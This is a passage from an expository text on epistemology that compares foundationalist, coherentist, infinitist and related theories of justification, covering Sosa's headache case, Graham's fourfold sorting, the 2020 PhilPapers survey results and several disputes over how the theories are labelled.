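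According to Sosa, the two sides still disagree about whether anything besides relations among beliefs is an ultimate source of justification. He tests this with a man who has a splitting headache and believes that he has one. Suppose we replace this belief with its denial and change the few beliefs closely connected with it, such as his belief that he is in pain. His beliefs cohere as well as before, but his new belief that he has no headache is not justified. The obvious explanation is the headache itself, which is neither a belief nor a relation among beliefs.

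A coherentist might reply that nobody can be wrong about having a headache, but would then have to extend this infallibility to other sensations and to the shape of a table, because Sosa can construct similar cases about them. That would concede one of traditional foundationalism's most disputed doctrines. The better reply is to include the headache among the things that must cohere. The coherentist must then explain why the man can't ignore it, which is the same problem that Ric's experience of the opera raised.

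### Graham's sorting

Graham, in *Theorizing Justification*, divides theories of justification in a different way. He asks whether justification makes a belief actually likely to be true, or whether it requires only that the person pursue the truth in a proper way. He also asks whether philosophers can discover by reflection alone which ways of forming beliefs provide justification, or whether they have to investigate the world. The two questions give four positions:

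| | Justified beliefs are actually likely to be true | Justified beliefs aim at truth in a proper way |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection alone can reveal what justifies | Cartesianism | Intuitionism |
| Only empirical investigation can reveal it | Reliabilism | Pragmatism |

The four positions differ over why perception might justify a belief. Cartesians think perception must be reliable in every possible world to do so. Reliabilists require only that it be reliable in the circumstances where people use it. Intuitionists think relying on perception is necessarily a proper way to pursue the truth, whether or not it succeeds. Pragmatists think perception justifies beliefs if relying on it accords with the relevant community's deepest norms.

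Graham's division separates philosophers whom the fivefold sorting puts together. Fumerton, Huemer and Goldman are all foundationalists, but Graham classes Fumerton as a Cartesian, Huemer as an intuitionist and Goldman as a reliabilist. This difference explains why Huemer and a simple reliabilist disagree about whether the demon's victim has justified beliefs.

Graham also finds at least five theories behind the label "modest foundationalism", which differ over the sources they accept. Suppose someone sees a train leave and a stranger tells them that another has been cancelled. One kind of modest foundationalist accepts only deduction, introspection and simple necessary truths, so on that view neither belief has direct support. A second kind adds induction, explanation and memory. A third also adds perception, which supports the belief that the first train left. A fourth also accepts testimony,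 which supports the belief that the other was cancelled.

But Graham groups together philosophers whom the fivefold sorting separates. His pragmatists include Wittgenstein, Williams, Rorty and Peirce. Wittgenstein inspired the quietists, Rorty presented his view as a kind of coherentism, and Aikin reads the early Peirce as an infinitist. Graham also suggests that BonJour's early coherentism may have been Cartesian, and he classes BonJour's later foundationalism as Cartesian too. BonJour's change of mind about the structure of justification may therefore not appear in Graham's table.

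Graham thinks the choice between foundations and coherence matters less than textbooks suggest, because a coherentist version of each of his four positions is possible but implausible. He argues that if coherence consists of ordinary inferential relations, coherentism is only a kind of foundationalism. This argument is too quick because, as he states the principles, deduction and induction justify a conclusion only conditionally, so they cannot serve as foundations. A holist must also claim that many such relations together can justify beliefs unconditionally, which foundationalists deny.

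### What philosophers say they accept

According to PhilPeople's *Justification*, which gives results from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 950 philosophers answered a question about theories of justification. The question offered four theories:

| Theory | Accept or lean towards it | Chose it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reliabilism | 33.6% | 28.8% |
| Non-reliabilist foundationalism | 25.2% | 21.8% |
| Coherentism | 23.7% | 19.2% |
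| Infinitism | 2.0% | 1.5% |

The figures in the middle column include people who accepted more than one answer, so they can't be added together. About 225 people favoured coherentism, for example, and about 43 of them also accepted another answer. In the survey, 7.0 per cent of respondents accepted a combination of views and 10.5 per cent were undecided. Infinitism's 2 per cent amounts to 19 people.

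Reliabilism leads the list, but most reliabilists are also foundationalists about the structure of justification, which is why the survey offered *non-reliabilist* foundationalism as the alternative. If we count all reliabilists as foundationalists, between 55 and 59 per cent of respondents favoured some form of foundationalism.

Foundherentism and quietism were not among the survey's options, so its results don't measure how popular they are. Philosophers could write in an alternative. Haack's name appeared three times in these answers, as did phrases like "default and challenge", the name of Williams's view. These counts are much too small to compare with the figures for the listed theories.

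In 2015 Berker wrote that "now almost everyone is a foundationalist", but nearly a quarter of respondents to a 2020 survey favoured coherentism. The survey included philosophers outside epistemology, and coherentism is more popular among moral philosophers. Some respondents may also have used the word loosely. Graham suspects that some self-described coherentists are only rejecting the Cartesian demand for near-certain foundations, which most foundationalists also reject.

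### Disputes about labels

In *Epistemic Compatibilism*, Harker argues that the mildest forms of foundationalism and coherentism are compatible. The regress argument requires only that some beliefs get *part* of their justification from something other than beliefs. The coherentist argument he examines, that every belief open to error involves inference, shows at most that every belief gets *part* of its justification from other beliefs. Both claims can be true. He pictures beliefs as glass spheres joined by pipes, with justification as the liquid. Liquid can flow round the system only if some comes from outside or is already in one of the spheres, but a sphere that starts with liquid can also receive more from the others. Harker thinks it matters little whether we call such a view foundationalist or coherentist.

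He is right about the theory he describes, but we can still ask what would happen if we closed the pipes. A weak foundationalist thinks some spheres would still contain liquid, because experience alone gives some beliefs a little justification. Someone who thinks experience supports beliefs only jointly with other beliefs must say that every sphere would be empty. They really disagree about where justification comes from, and this disagreement separates weak foundationalism from foundherentism, if anything does.

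The same question helps classify coherentists who give a special role to observations or spontaneous beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, depending on the role, some of these theories may be forms of weak foundationalism. If a coherentist grants that a spontaneous belief has some credibility before other beliefs fit with it, the two views differ only in name. If the coherentist denies this, the two sides disagree about whether two such beliefs that fit together can justify each other without any initial credibility.

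Other disputes arise because philosophers are answering different questions. Howard-Snyder and Coffman, in *Three Arguments Against Foundationalism*, point out that Klein often writes about how a person can go on *giving* reasons, while foundationalists want to explain how a belief can *be* justified by inference. Klein has said that the ancient sceptics could grant that some claims have warrant of their own. On his reading, they object only that it is irrational to knowingly argue as a foundationalist. Howard-Snyder and Coffman think criticising foundationalism on these grounds faults it for not doing something it was never meant to do.

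Howard-Snyder and Coffman also argue that infinitism and foundationalism can both be true. Suppose that nobody could have a justified belief without being disposed to accept an endless series of reasons for it. Evan's belief that a ball is red might still be justified by the way the ball looks, and not by any of those reasons. Klein can restore the conflict by claiming that a belief is justified only if the person can show that it is likely to be true. They reject this claim because small children have justified beliefs that they can't defend, and so do adults who are too shocked or shy to argue. This disagreement is about what justification requires, and not only about what to call the theories.

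Quietism and foundationalism can also be nearly the same. Wright says that people are entitled to trust that there is a material world, and some foundationalists say that people have default justification for assuming that the lighting is normal. If default justification makes an assumption probable, the two views differ, because Wright's entitlement doesn't. The foundationalist then avoids the leaching problem but must explain where the probability comes from. If default justification doesn't make the assumption probable, the views differ only in name, and the foundationalist also faces the leaching problem.
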